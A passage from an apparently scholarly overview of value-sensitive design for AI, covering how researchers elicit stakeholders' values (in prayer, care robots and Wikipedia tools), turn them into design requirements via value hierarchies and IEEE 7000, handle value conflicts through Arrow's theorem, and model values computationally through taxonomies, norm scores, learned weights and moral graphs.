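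Halfaker was both an interviewee and an author of the study, although he took no part in analysing the interviews. The team posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum, where editors confirmed the five values and stressed human authority above all. This is a better check than most interview studies get, but it could reach only people who were still active on Wikipedia. The team found newcomers hard to recruit, and people who had left after an automated tool reversed their edits were unlikely to be reading the forum. Their absence may partly explain the apparent harmony between groups.

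### Prayer

In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied prayer, an activity whose product is much less obvious. Eight South Korean Christians in their twenties, seven of them Protestants, kept a diary of their prayers for two weeks and wrote 113 entries. They recorded where they prayed, what they said, how they felt, and what an imaginary magical tool could do to help. The team also interviewed them before and after the diary period to get more detail.

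Kwon and colleagues found four values. Self-reflection meant going over the day honestly and trying to become a better person. Participants found serenity in unburdening themselves, and in taking a friend's remark or a line in a book as an answer to a prayer. Community could make prayer moving, but one woman could not pray deeply in church when someone might see her cry. Authenticity, a sincere connection with God, was the most important value, and many thought technology would disturb it.

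One participant had tried a prayer assistant based on ChatGPT. He was dissatisfied because it "wrote everything about my situation for me" and left him no room for contemplation. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions, although it took more effort.

The researchers then designed four imaginary AI systems and showed them to 21 Christians, five of whom had kept diaries. One would search messages, photos and other personal data for things to be thankful for. Another would bring back old entries from a prayer journal, a third would ask probing questions about a prayer, and the last would show related prayers by other people.

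Fourteen of the 21 participants were inclined to use the system that found reasons for gratitude, more than for any other system. Yet it also prompted some of the strongest doubts about authenticity. Participants said the purpose of the prayer was to look back quietly over the day and find those reasons. In MacIntyre's terms, the system would have removed an internal good by supplying the list for them. A team that asked only whether people would use the system could have taken their answers as approval.

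The participants were young, comfortable with technology, and reacting to storyboards. Older believers or people of other faiths might answer differently, and Kwon and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They argue that designers should treat leaving AI out as a legitimate choice, which few elicitation exercises allow for.

### Asking about an activity that may disappear

The man who tried ChatGPT learned something about prayer by having part of it done for him. Skilled people may overlook what they value in an activity while nothing threatens it. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, when they asked 18 designers to sketch a future AI product around a value of their choice. The designers recognised possible harms more readily than they described what fulfilling the value would look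 like. Inventing a product in a short session is very different from losing a job you have done for years, but the result suggests that asking "What would you hate to lose?" may get a better answer than "What do you value?"

Displacement also changes who counts as a user. If a robot does all the lifting, carers become indirect stakeholders at most, and the next list of stakeholders may omit both those who lose their jobs and those who would have learned the skill later. The Wikipedia study shows how easily people can be left out even when researchers try to recruit widely. A team can guard against this by drawing up the list before introducing the machine and by explaining any omissions, as Friedman and colleagues ask.

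The questions are also hypothetical. Someone who has never lived with a machine has to predict what it would be like, and opinions can shift quickly once people have experience. One of the diary keepers remembered that before the pandemic, people had regarded remote worship as heresy. Friedman and colleagues recommend mock-ups, prototypes and field trials for technologies that do not exist yet. These work better than a questionnaire. The Japanese carers who disliked the lifting robot Hug, for example, had one in the building, so they could say what was wrong with it. But a trial of a few weeks cannot show what people will value after ten years without the old activity.

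### From what people value to what a design should respect

Even a perfect report of what people value doesn't settle whether an AI system should, morally, serve those values. One of the diary keepers complained that Korean churches judge prayers harshly for being too short or using the wrong words. An AI system that corrected prayers by those standards would serve a value the community holds, but it might make praying worse.

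Critics such as Noëmi Manders-Huits, and later Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn, have argued that value sensitive design gives designers no way to distinguish morally relevant values from what stakeholders merely prefer. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* describes this criticism and adds that the method's founders leave it open to any ethical theory and let those involved decide what makes a value moral. Designers of AI systems face a related problem. According to IEAI (2026), a research institute in Munich, most widely used systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values.

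A list of universal values would give designers a standard that does not depend on the interviews. Friedman and her colleague Peter Kahn proposed twelve ethically important values, including human welfare, privacy, autonomy, trust and freedom from bias. Liao and Muller report two complaints about this list. One is that nobody has the standing to declare such values for complex technologies in changing societies. The other, that the choice of values favours western, liberal ideas, came from Muller himself and Alan Borning, one of the developers of value sensitive design. Muller and Borning wanted researchers to find out how the listed values work in a particular setting and to look for others not on the list.

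The list is still in use. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, had 17 early-career AI researchers match it to the cards in a toolkit for building AI responsibly, and found that the two aligned closely. Both were written for technologists, so the overlap is unsurprising and does not show whether either would suit a dairy farmer. When researchers in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) discussed using language models in their work, they named both values that belong to research (scientific integrity and replicability) and values they would uphold anywhere (respect and sustainability). It seems sensible to use the universal list to check for what an interview may have missed, but not to replace the interview. Widespread agreement on a value would not by itself make it a moral one.

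Another reply is to use moral theory. Van Wynsberghe takes her values from care ethics, and then has to defend care ethics to people who don't share it. The Vienna experiment used three theories instead of choosing one, but its results suggest that a theory is better for producing candidate values than for judging them. For each product, more than half of the students brought up privacy when they named their maxims, and the researchers suspected that some were repeating what everyone talks about. Someone could also offer economic growth as a universal law without thinking very hard about it.

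Without a ready-made list or theory, interviewers can still make progress by asking "why?", because other people can question a reason but not a bare preference. If a worshipper rejects an AI system because it leaves no room for contemplation, others can say whether contemplation matters that much in prayer. They could do this in the joint deliberation that van de Poel recommends. A group can still agree on a bad reason, so the deliberation should include people hurt by the group's standards, such as the diary keeper who hated praying in front of others because they would judge him.

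## Turning values into design requirements

Even if carers, residents and relatives agree that a lifting robot should respect dignity and keep people safe, an engineer can't build a robot from that agreement alone. Someone has to decide how fast the robot moves, who may start it and what happens if a resident cries out, and then explain how those decisions relate to dignity or safety.

### The values hierarchy

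In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is what respecting a value involves in a particular setting, and a design requirement is a property of the product that someone can check. Designers work down the hierarchy by specifying, or adding detail about the setting at each step. They work back up by asking what each requirement is for.

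His example is housing for laying hens. Designers of battery cages originally cared mostly about how many eggs a hen laid and how much feed it needed. When animal welfare became a public concern, biologists who study animal behaviour worked out what hens need, including living space, a nest, a perch and somewhere to scratch and bathe in dust. Governments then turned these norms into numerical requirements. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) gives one version, in which enough living space meant at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

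Nobody can deduce a requirement of 450 cm² from "animal welfare" alone. Each step from value to norm to requirement takes judgement and knowledge of the subject, so van de Poel gives tests for whether a specification is adequate. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be a sufficient one. Any design that meets the requirements must also meet the norm. In later lecture slides, van de Poel reduces these tests to the question of whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value.

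In *Enriched cages do not meet the welfare needs of laying hens*, the campaign group Compassion in World Farming (2026) argues that the cages allowed by European law give hens too little space. The law phased out ordinary battery cages by 2012 but still allowed "enriched" ones with a nest, a perch and litter. These give each hen 750 cm², but a hen needs about 1,190 cm² to bathe in dust and 1,316 cm² to turn around. If these figures are right, the design requirement doesn't satisfy the norm, though the norm itself is sound. The comparison is a little unfair, because hens share the floor and one can spread out while the others keep clear. But they can't all do it at once, and the group also complains that they have to compete for resources.

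### A hierarchy for the lifting robot

A hierarchy for a robot that lifts residents might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a real team would need to find its own in trials.

| Value | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Residents have a say in whether and when the lift happens | The robot starts only after the resident agrees by voice or button, or a carer confirms for a resident who cannot |
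| Dignity | Residents know what is about to happen | A spoken warning comes at least three seconds before each movement |
| Dignity | The carer can attend to the resident | The carer can work the controls while facing the resident, with one hand free |
| Safety | Residents do not fall | The robot refuses loads above its limit and keeps hold of the resident if the power fails |
| Safety | The movement does not jolt or hurt | The robot lifts no faster than 10 cm per second |
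| Safety | Anyone nearby can stop the lift | The robot stops within half a second of someone pressing the button |

The requirements for a warning and a free hand come from the nursing analysis, in which carers announced each movement and a remote control could take a nurse's eyes off the patient. A tester could check most of the requirements with a stopwatch and a set of weights. Consent is harder to test, because carers may disagree about whether a sound made by a resident with dementia means yes.

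If we read the hierarchy upwards, the speed limit is there to prevent jolts, for the sake of safety. It may also serve dignity, since a person swung quickly through the air is likely to feel treated like an object. If the manufacturer then requires the robot to finish a transfer in 90 seconds, the aim is probably to save staff time. That aim is respectable, but it isn't on the list, and it will make the warnings and the speed limit harder to keep. The team should either add efficiency to the top of the hierarchy, where people can argue about it, or drop the requirement.

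The hierarchy is also insufficient, because a robot could meet all six requirements and still carry a half-dressed resident past an open door. The team needs at least one more norm, about keeping people covered and out of view, and would probably find others by testing a prototype.

### When designers disagree

Two sensible designers could agree on everything above the first requirement in the table and still disagree about who should start the lift. One thinks dignity means control over your own life, so the resident should have the button and not have to wait for a carer. The other thinks it means being respected by other people, so a carer should start the lift and stay within reach.

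People have different conceptions of dignity. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) argue in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that people often overlook how such differences lead to different requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute would like to add a fourth level to the hierarchy, between values and norms, to make the choice of conception visible. It cites an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum. To protect privacy in a hospital's records, designers might let authorised staff see only certain fields. A critic who understands privacy as control over information about oneself might instead give only the patient access by default.

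It helps to know what a disagreement is about. Van de Poel distinguishes disputes about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, how to conceive of it and how to specify it. If the designers disagreed only about whether 5 or 10 cm per second is gentle enough, they could try both speeds with volunteers, but they couldn't settle what dignity is that way. They may still be able to agree on a robot, because people can accept the same requirements for different reasons, as in the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. In a nursing home, for example, both designers might accept that the resident's button works only when a carer is within reach. In a private house, that restriction would defeat the purpose for someone who wants to get up alone at night.

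### Combining rankings

Values conflict when they favour different options and none of them always takes precedence. Imagine a care home choosing between a robot that lifts alone, a mechanical lift that a carer steers and an exoskeleton that a carer wears. It might rank them as follows:

| Value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers' backs | Robot | Steered lift | Exoskeleton |
| Safety | Steered lift | Exoskeleton | Robot |
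| Comfort | Exoskeleton | Robot | Steered lift |

The home can't settle the choice by picking the option that does better on most of the values, because each option loses to another. The robot beats the steered lift on protecting backs and on comfort. The steered lift beats the exoskeleton on backs and safety. The exoskeleton beats the robot on safety and comfort.

Another way of counting might avoid the circle, but it will have some other defect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method can turn several people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. With values in place of people, the conditions are:

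- The result ranks all the options consistently. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- The method works whatever rankings the values produce.
- If every value puts A above B, so does the result.
- Whether A comes above B depends only on how the values rank those two, and not on some third option.
- No single value dictates the result.

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every set of rankings, but a team can still find the answer in a particular case, such as when one option is best on every value. *The Role of Social Choice Theory and Arrow's Theorem in Engineering Design* describes a broad debate over whether the theorem applies to engineering at all. Some engineers think Arrow's conditions are unreasonable for technical criteria. The philosopher Maarten Franssen replied in 2005 that they are just as reasonable there as in voting. The more useful point for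 a designer is that Arrow allowed only rankings, which discard measurements an engineer may have, such as how many kilograms each device takes off a carer's back.

When designs are scored numerically, however, their ranking can depend on the weights and scoring method, even if the designs stay the same. Van de Poel discusses software that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. One woman was refused the drugs because of a high score, probably caused by medicine for her pets. A system that explained its scores might have exposed the mistake, but it might also intrude on people's privacy. In his illustration, design A scores 5 for privacy and 1 for explainability, B scores 3 and 3, and C scores 2 and 5. With weights of 3 for privacy and 2 for explainability, the totals are 17, 15 and 16, so A ranks first. With equal weights, C ranks first. If the team keeps the original weights but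 gives the best design on each value 3 points, the next 2 and the worst 1, A still ranks first, but B moves ahead of C by 10 points to 9.

### Ways of dealing with a conflict

Each of the usual methods gets round Arrow's theorem by giving something up.

| Method | What the team does | Assumption it gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Converts every gain and loss into money | That only rankings are available; money puts all values on one scale | Some losses have no convincing price |
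| Direct trade-offs | Decides how much of one value makes up for a loss in another | That units of different values cannot be compared | People refuse some exchanges |
| Maximin | Picks the option whose worst score is least bad | That levels of different values cannot be compared | It ignores large gains elsewhere |
| Thresholds | Accepts any option that is good enough on every value | That the method must rank all options | Several options may pass, or none |
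| Respecification | Reasons about what the values require and specifies them again | That the method must rank all options | It can water a value down |
| Innovation | Looks for a new design that eases the conflict | That the method must rank all options | There may be no such design |

Cost-benefit analysis works fairly well for the price of a robot and the sick leave it prevents, but it is much less convincing for a resident's fear of being lifted. Even when people have tried to put a price on something, the result depends on how they ask the question. For example, people demand more money to give up a piece of nature than they would pay to keep it. Someone who would betray a friend for a large enough sum has arguably not understood friendship. The same objection applies to trade-offs between values, even when no money is involved.

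Thresholds avoid this by setting a minimum for each value that can't be traded away for gains in another. The search for a new refrigerator coolant, after governments banned the ones that damage the ozone layer, shows why thresholds are appealing and why they are hard to set. Engineers wanted a coolant that was non-toxic, did not burn and did not stay in the atmosphere for long. The last two conflict, because adding hydrogen shortens a coolant's life in the atmosphere but makes it more flammable. Two engineers set a minimum for each property, and only one of the main candidates, HFC-134a, met them all. Industry preferred it.

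Environmental groups thought the environmental minimum was too lenient, since HFC-134a contributes heavily to global warming. Greenpeace persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant instead, and a German certification body approved the refrigerator as safe. Other European manufacturers followed. They could do so because safety now meant a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, whereas earlier it had meant a coolant that doesn't burn. This respecification seems legitimate, since people care about whether their kitchen explodes and not about the chemistry. It would have been a cheat if the new refrigerators had exploded more often. (Designers may also have to respecify a value after release, when its meaning has changed.)

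Innovation can remove the need to choose between conflicting values. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in Zeeland. This would have been safe but destroyed a valuable tidal habitat. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that stays open and closes only when a flood threatens, and the Dutch eventually built one. HAL, the exoskeleton that takes some of the weight while the nurse holds the patient, is a similar attempt.

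*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) is about AI entering activities that people used to carry out. It recommends that a team start with innovation, then fill in a grid with a row for each group of stakeholders and a column for each value, and then work out the design. For example, a French company wanted to recommend music by little-known artists. Listeners wanted suggestions they would like, and artists wanted the same chance of being heard as stars. The system therefore recommends music moderately different from what a listener already likes, such as dub for someone who likes trip hop, and adjusts how different the music is if the listener complains. Muhlenbach presents this as respecting all the values, but it looks more like a well-chosen compromise between variety and usefulness.

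Van de Poel doubts that any one approach is best in all situations. A reasonable order is to rule out designs that violate a clear moral obligation, then look for better designs, and weigh the values against each other only among those that remain. For the lifting robot, a team could insist that nobody is lifted against their will and then negotiate over a few centimetres per second of speed. Nursing home residents are rarely the most powerful stakeholders in such negotiations, and Van de Poel warns that powerful stakeholders may get a compromise that all the negotiators accept but that is still morally unacceptable.

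### IEEE 7000

A company that does all this informally may be unable to explain two years later why the robot has a speed limit. IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, turns the work into a documented process. IEEE approved it in June 2021 after five years of drafting. According to *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the working group replied to more than a thousand comments. The international edition (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) describes its use as wholly voluntary and gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness.

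The team first describes how the system will operate and in what setting. It then elicits values by asking stakeholders the questions about consequences, character and maxims that the Vienna students answered. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how the team, guided by a specialist called a Value Lead, groups the answers into core values and the more concrete qualities that express them. "Informed consent", for example, is a quality of privacy. Stakeholders rarely think of every quality, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy.

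Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They must consider, among other things, whether the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and whether the leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities. The standard avoids treating core values as trade-offs, but Arrow's problem remains because people who rank the values differently still have to agree on one ranking. If the top value took priority in every later conflict, it would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, which his conditions exclude.

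The team next turns each quality into an "ethical value requirement", with a measurable threshold where possible. For informed consent, the requirements might be that users can find the information instantly and that laypeople understand it. Some requirements concern the organisation. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of an app that tracks older customers in a fashion shop so that they can call for help. The app is useless unless the shop employs enough staff to respond. A care home would similarly have to put a carer on the shift to accompany the lift, because changing the robot's settings would not provide one. Finally, the team uses risk analysis to derive technical requirements, and keeps a Value Register in which others can trace each requirement back to a value.

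### Do these processes change products?

Research on IEEE 7000 has mostly counted the values people find. Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler report that participants in three case studies each identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a start-up offering medical consultations by video, students found 54 ways the platform might harm a value and 63 values it might promote. But a company can record such values in a register and still ship the product it had already planned.

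Students who had read a standard list of values thought privacy was the main issue for the fashion shop's app. Students who hadn't read the list, but had visited the shop and talked to older customers, chose helpfulness. Either the list or the visit could explain the difference, so we can't tell how much harm the list did.

To find out whether the process matters, researchers must compare finished products made with and without it. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen (2024) proposed such a comparison in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*. Some teams building AI for government would use a toolbox based on value sensitive design, and a control group would not. Experts would then judge whether each finished system embodied the values chosen at the start, and interviews would show whether the developers had become more aware of ethical problems. This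 is the right comparison, though experts who know which teams had the toolbox might favour those teams' systems. In 2024 the researchers were still working out the details and had no results.

They would also need a way to recognise a value in a finished system, which Van de Poel (2015) named as one of four challenges in *Design for values in engineering*. Some requirements are easier to check than others. An inspector can see whether a hen cage has a nest, and farmers who kept using ordinary battery cages after 2012 were breaking the law. If a software company drops a requirement from its Value Register, it may face no penalty, and its customers may never notice.

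## Representing values in a form a machine can use

A robot can obey a speed limit without any record of why the limit exists. This works until a resident starts to slip and the robot could catch them only by moving faster. To choose sensibly, its program would need some representation of what the limit is for and what else matters. A value model represents values, and their relations or weights, explicitly enough for a designer or a program to reason with them.

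Most researchers who build value models are working on "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They share that aim but differ in how they model values and define the term. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 papers and found that definitions varied widely and that some papers gave none.

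| Model | Input | Computation | Output | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Values, properties a program can check, and importance weights | Checks each property and averages the results | A score for how well behaviour fits the values | Worked examples for a mutual-aid app |
| Norm score | A norm, a model of the world, and preferences between states | Averages the change in preference along every path | A score for each norm and value | Worked examples and a simple game |
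| Learned value system | Comparisons on each value, then a person's choices | Learns what each value means, then its weight | Weights that reproduce the choices | Simulated firefighters and drivers |
| Moral graph | Interviews, and votes on which value is wiser | Ranks values by direct and indirect votes | The leading values for each context | A study of 500 Americans |

### Taxonomies with properties at the bottom

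In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) arrange values in a diagram much like van de Poel's values hierarchy, but the middle contains more specific versions of a value and the bottom contains properties that a program can check. Each entry can have several parents, so "equal treatment" can come under both social justice and equality.

Osman and d'Inverno's running example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday problems, such as covering a shift or borrowing chairs for a party. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who asked for help but never offered it. A program could check this by comparing how often a member asks for help with how often the member has helped. Osman and d'Inverno point out that this would penalise people who volunteer but never get chosen, so a later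 version might count offers instead. A community supporting older people rejected give and take, because the older people usually only ask for help, and took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

Each node also has an importance, from −1 for a value people oppose to 1 for one they fully support. A parent's importance is the average of its children's, so fairness can't be rated as vital if every form of it is rated as trivial. To adapt the taxonomy to a new group, designers add the nodes it needs and set the importance of irrelevant ones to zero. The model can also record what one person believes another person's values are, which would be useful in a care home where carers misjudge what their colleagues think. Osman and d'Inverno leave for later the question of how a group should agree on a shared taxonomy.

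The program then scores behaviour with a weighted average,

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,s_i$$

where *N* is the number of properties, *I* is the importance of each one and *s* is how far the behaviour satisfies it. In their example, a community satisfies give and take to degree 0.5, with importance 1, and even division of work to degree 0.9, with importance 0.5. The score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. That is better than it looks, since a community that satisfied both properties completely would get only 0.75. The score is more useful for comparing two sets of rules under the same taxonomy than as a mark out of one.

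The printed definition of give and take contains an error. According to the written description, a member's requests should not exceed the member's offers, but the formula divides requests by offers and requires the result to be above 1. An app that ran the formula as printed would reward members for requesting more than they offer, which the mothers wanted to prevent. Anyone who reads the formula can find and correct the mistake, but it would be much harder to find inside a neural network. This is a good argument for writing values out as formulas.

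The examples show how to calculate a score, but not whether the app's users would agree with it. Osman and d'Inverno are also working with doctors at a hospital in Barcelona to model four values from medical ethics and give feedback on medical decisions. Other researchers have derived taxonomies from data. *Values in the Wild* organizes 3,307 values that Claude expressed in conversations, but the lowest nodes of its taxonomy are names of values, not properties that can be checked.

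### Scoring a norm

Managers can usually change a rule more easily than they can change behaviour. Those running a care home might consider requiring a carer to be present whenever a resident is lifted, and want to know how far this norm would serve the residents' sense of security. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* describes functions that score how far a norm promotes or demotes a value, and notes that researchers often use them without defining them mathematically. It names one exception, *Value alignment* by Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), which treats values as preferences between states of the world.

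Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, build on that work. They consider every path the world could take while the norm is in force, where a path is a series of transitions from one state to the next. For each transition, they ask how much better or worse the new state is according to the value. They average these changes along each path and then across all the paths. A norm's alignment with a value is therefore the average change in value-based preference over the state transitions that follow when the norm is in force:

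$$D(n,v)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{t=1}^{L_k}R_v(s_{k,t-1},\,s_{k,t})\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of paths possible under norm *n*, *L* is the number of transitions in a path, and *s* is the state that path *k* has reached after *t* transitions. *R* compares the states before and after each transition by value *v*, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is positive when the later state is better. (Barez and Torr state the opposite sign at one point, but their example works only with the sign used here.) To compare two norms, we subtract one norm's score from the other's.

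In one example, a self-driving car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. If the norm is always to drive slowly, the car stays safe, and the norm scores 0 for safety because nothing changes. If the norm is to drive fast when safe, the car may become unsafe, a change of −0.2, and then have an accident, a further change of −0.4. That path averages −0.3, and the average over the four possible paths is about −0.22. Driving slowly is therefore better aligned with safety, though it might do worse on efficiency.

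A score based on change can be misleading. A norm that kept the car in a ditch would also score 0, because nothing would get worse. If the preference between two states is the difference in how good they are, the ups and downs along a path also cancel out. Suppose a resident's sense of security is 0.8 in bed, drops to 0.2 in the air and returns to 0.8 in the wheelchair (these numbers are invented). The changes of −0.6 and +0.6 average 0, the same as for a resident who felt secure throughout. The score would not reflect what the Weimar carers achieved by announcing each movement and holding frightened residents by the hand. A modeller could fix this by scoring the states as well as the changes between them.

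Barez and Torr acknowledge other limits. Their formula treats all paths as equally likely, so a freak accident counts as much as an ordinary journey. It requires listing every path, which is impossible in a large, complicated world, and it doesn't allow for values that change. They had not tested it on real data. Montes and Sierra (2020) applied the earlier version to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, and used it to define value-based versions of equilibrium and optimality. That game has far fewer states than a nursing home.

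### Learning weights from choices

People have to supply the scores and weights for these models. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for learning them instead. The method first learns what each value means in a particular setting, then how much weight each person gives it.

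In one example, a driver chooses between two routes. The city route is quick but uses a lot of fuel, so it scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. Its fuel saving outweighs the small delay, even though the driver cares more about time.

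To learn what the values mean, the program needs experts to compare pairs of action sequences, such as two journeys, on one value at a time. They also have to judge how much better one is than the other. If the two sequences have true scores *a* and *b*, the ideal judgement is

$$y=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}$$

which is 0.5 when they are equally good and close to 1 when the first is much better. A neural network then learns a score for each action in each situation, so that the totals reproduce these judgements. The size of the difference matters because the program will later add the values together. Knowing only that the motorway saves fuel would not tell us whether it saves enough to justify the delay.

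To learn the weights, the program starts with a guess and works out how someone with those weights would behave. It compares how often this imaginary person and the real one take each action in each situation, then adjusts the weights and repeats until the frequencies match. The technique is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters weigh professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against proximity, which means putting rescues ahead of almost everything else. The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true weights and correctly predicted over 99% of preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

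The other simulation used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai and three values. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program learned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. It still chose the same routes as the driver, and predicted 95% of preferences between random pairs of routes. Faster roads in this simulation also tend to save fuel, so drivers who care about speed and drivers who care about the environment choose similar routes.

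Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept this because they only need a model that reproduces a person's preferences. This is reasonable for planning routes in the same city, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what the driver values, or whether that has changed. If new cars or roads broke the link between time and fuel, the true weights and the learned ones could lead to different routes. Relearning the weights later could also produce different weights for a driver whose priorities had stayed the same.

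The simulated people followed exactly the rule the program assumes. They gave each value a fixed weight, added the values up, and all understood each value the same way. The program also had their complete decision rules, whereas in real life it would have only a sample of people's behaviour. So the tests are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. The team has tried a similar method on real data about single choices, but not yet on real sequences of decisions.

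### Graphs of wiser values

A learned weight represents how much a value matters to someone, but not why. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people for their reasons instead of using weights. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend will check that it is open and may also want somewhere intimate enough for a proper conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value. Values defined this way are more closely tied to particular situations than the lasting, general beliefs psychologists study.

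Participants picked one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. An interviewer based on the language model GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and what the participant paid attention to in similar choices. If someone replied with a slogan, the interviewer could ask for a personal story or ask about someone they admired. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Cards can separate values that share a name. For example, honesty may mean watching for ways their words could mislead to one person, while to another it may mean noticing whether what they say feels true to themselves.

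GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from the value on one card to the value on another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it with other concerns. When a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow between the two cards for that context. The cards and arrows form a "moral graph". PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages, then finds the leading values. It counts indirect support, so if people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, some of A's support passes to D.

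The 500 participants were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. They produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among those who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though the evidence is one value in one scenario. If the result held up, the method would be very useful for studying practices, since MacIntyre thought that only people with experience of a practice could judge its internal goods.

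The stories are the weakest part of the process. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each move looked like a gain in wisdom, and participants may have agreed partly because the stories were well told. Giving other participants the same pair of cards with the story running in the opposite direction would help show whether this happened. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias, and say the method may not work as well in very different cultures. They had not yet trained a model on the graph and tested it with users, so the figures show approval of the graph, not of any chatbot's behaviour.

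A larger group that includes all three has since taken up the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls for "thick" models of value, which record the reasons for values and their social meaning. A ranking of preferences looks the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or under pressure from others. Edelman and colleagues think plain text is also too loose, because an instruction to be helpful does not specify whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They use the moral graph as their case study, but admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations.

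### When a small change in weight reverses the design

A weighted sum lets anyone see how a decision depends on priorities. In this invented example, a care home is choosing between a robot that lifts residents on its own and a lift that a nurse guides.

| Design | Safety | Human contact |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lifting alone | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Nurse-guided lift | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If safety has weight *w* and human contact has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

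$$\text{Robot}=0.8w+0.1(1-w)=0.1+0.7w$$

$$\text{Nurse}=0.6w+0.7(1-w)=0.7-0.1w$$

These are equal when *w* = 0.75. The nurse-guided lift scores higher below that value, and the robot scores higher above it. At 0.75, safety has three times the weight of contact, so the robot's 0.2 lead on safety exactly offsets its 0.6 deficit on contact. If the home's weight on safety rises from 0.72 to 0.78, perhaps after a resident has a bad fall, the choice switches from the nurse-guided lift to the robot.

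A modeller could reply that this hardly matters, because the two designs have almost the same total near the threshold. At 0.78 the robot leads by only 0.646 to 0.622. That is a good reply if the home can switch back next week, but less convincing if it has bought the robots and laid off some of its nurses. The totals also don't show how different the designs are for residents, who get a slightly safer lift from one and far more company from the other.

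Errors in the scores or weights can change the decision just as a change in priorities can. If the robot's score for contact should have been 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.71. In the Shanghai simulation, the learned weight for efficiency was 0.22 too low. An error of that size would reverse the decision even for a home whose true weight on safety was 0.9. Showing the home the threshold would be better than showing only the winning design, because staff and residents can sensibly argue about whether safety matters three times as much as human contact, but not about whether 0.646 is better than 0.622.

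### What the models leave out

A value that nobody has listed gets a weight of zero in these sums, although nobody has decided it is worthless. A listed value can also have no effect. The uHelp taxonomy includes "fair reward" but no property that a program can check, so it contributes nothing to the score of 0.475. Osman and d'Inverno reply that some concepts can stay abstract for a time and that a taxonomy should grow as new needs arise, as theirs did when a second community began using the app. This works if someone notices that something is missing. An app user who can no longer ask for help will probably complain, but a nurse who is gradually getting worse at reading patients may not realise it.

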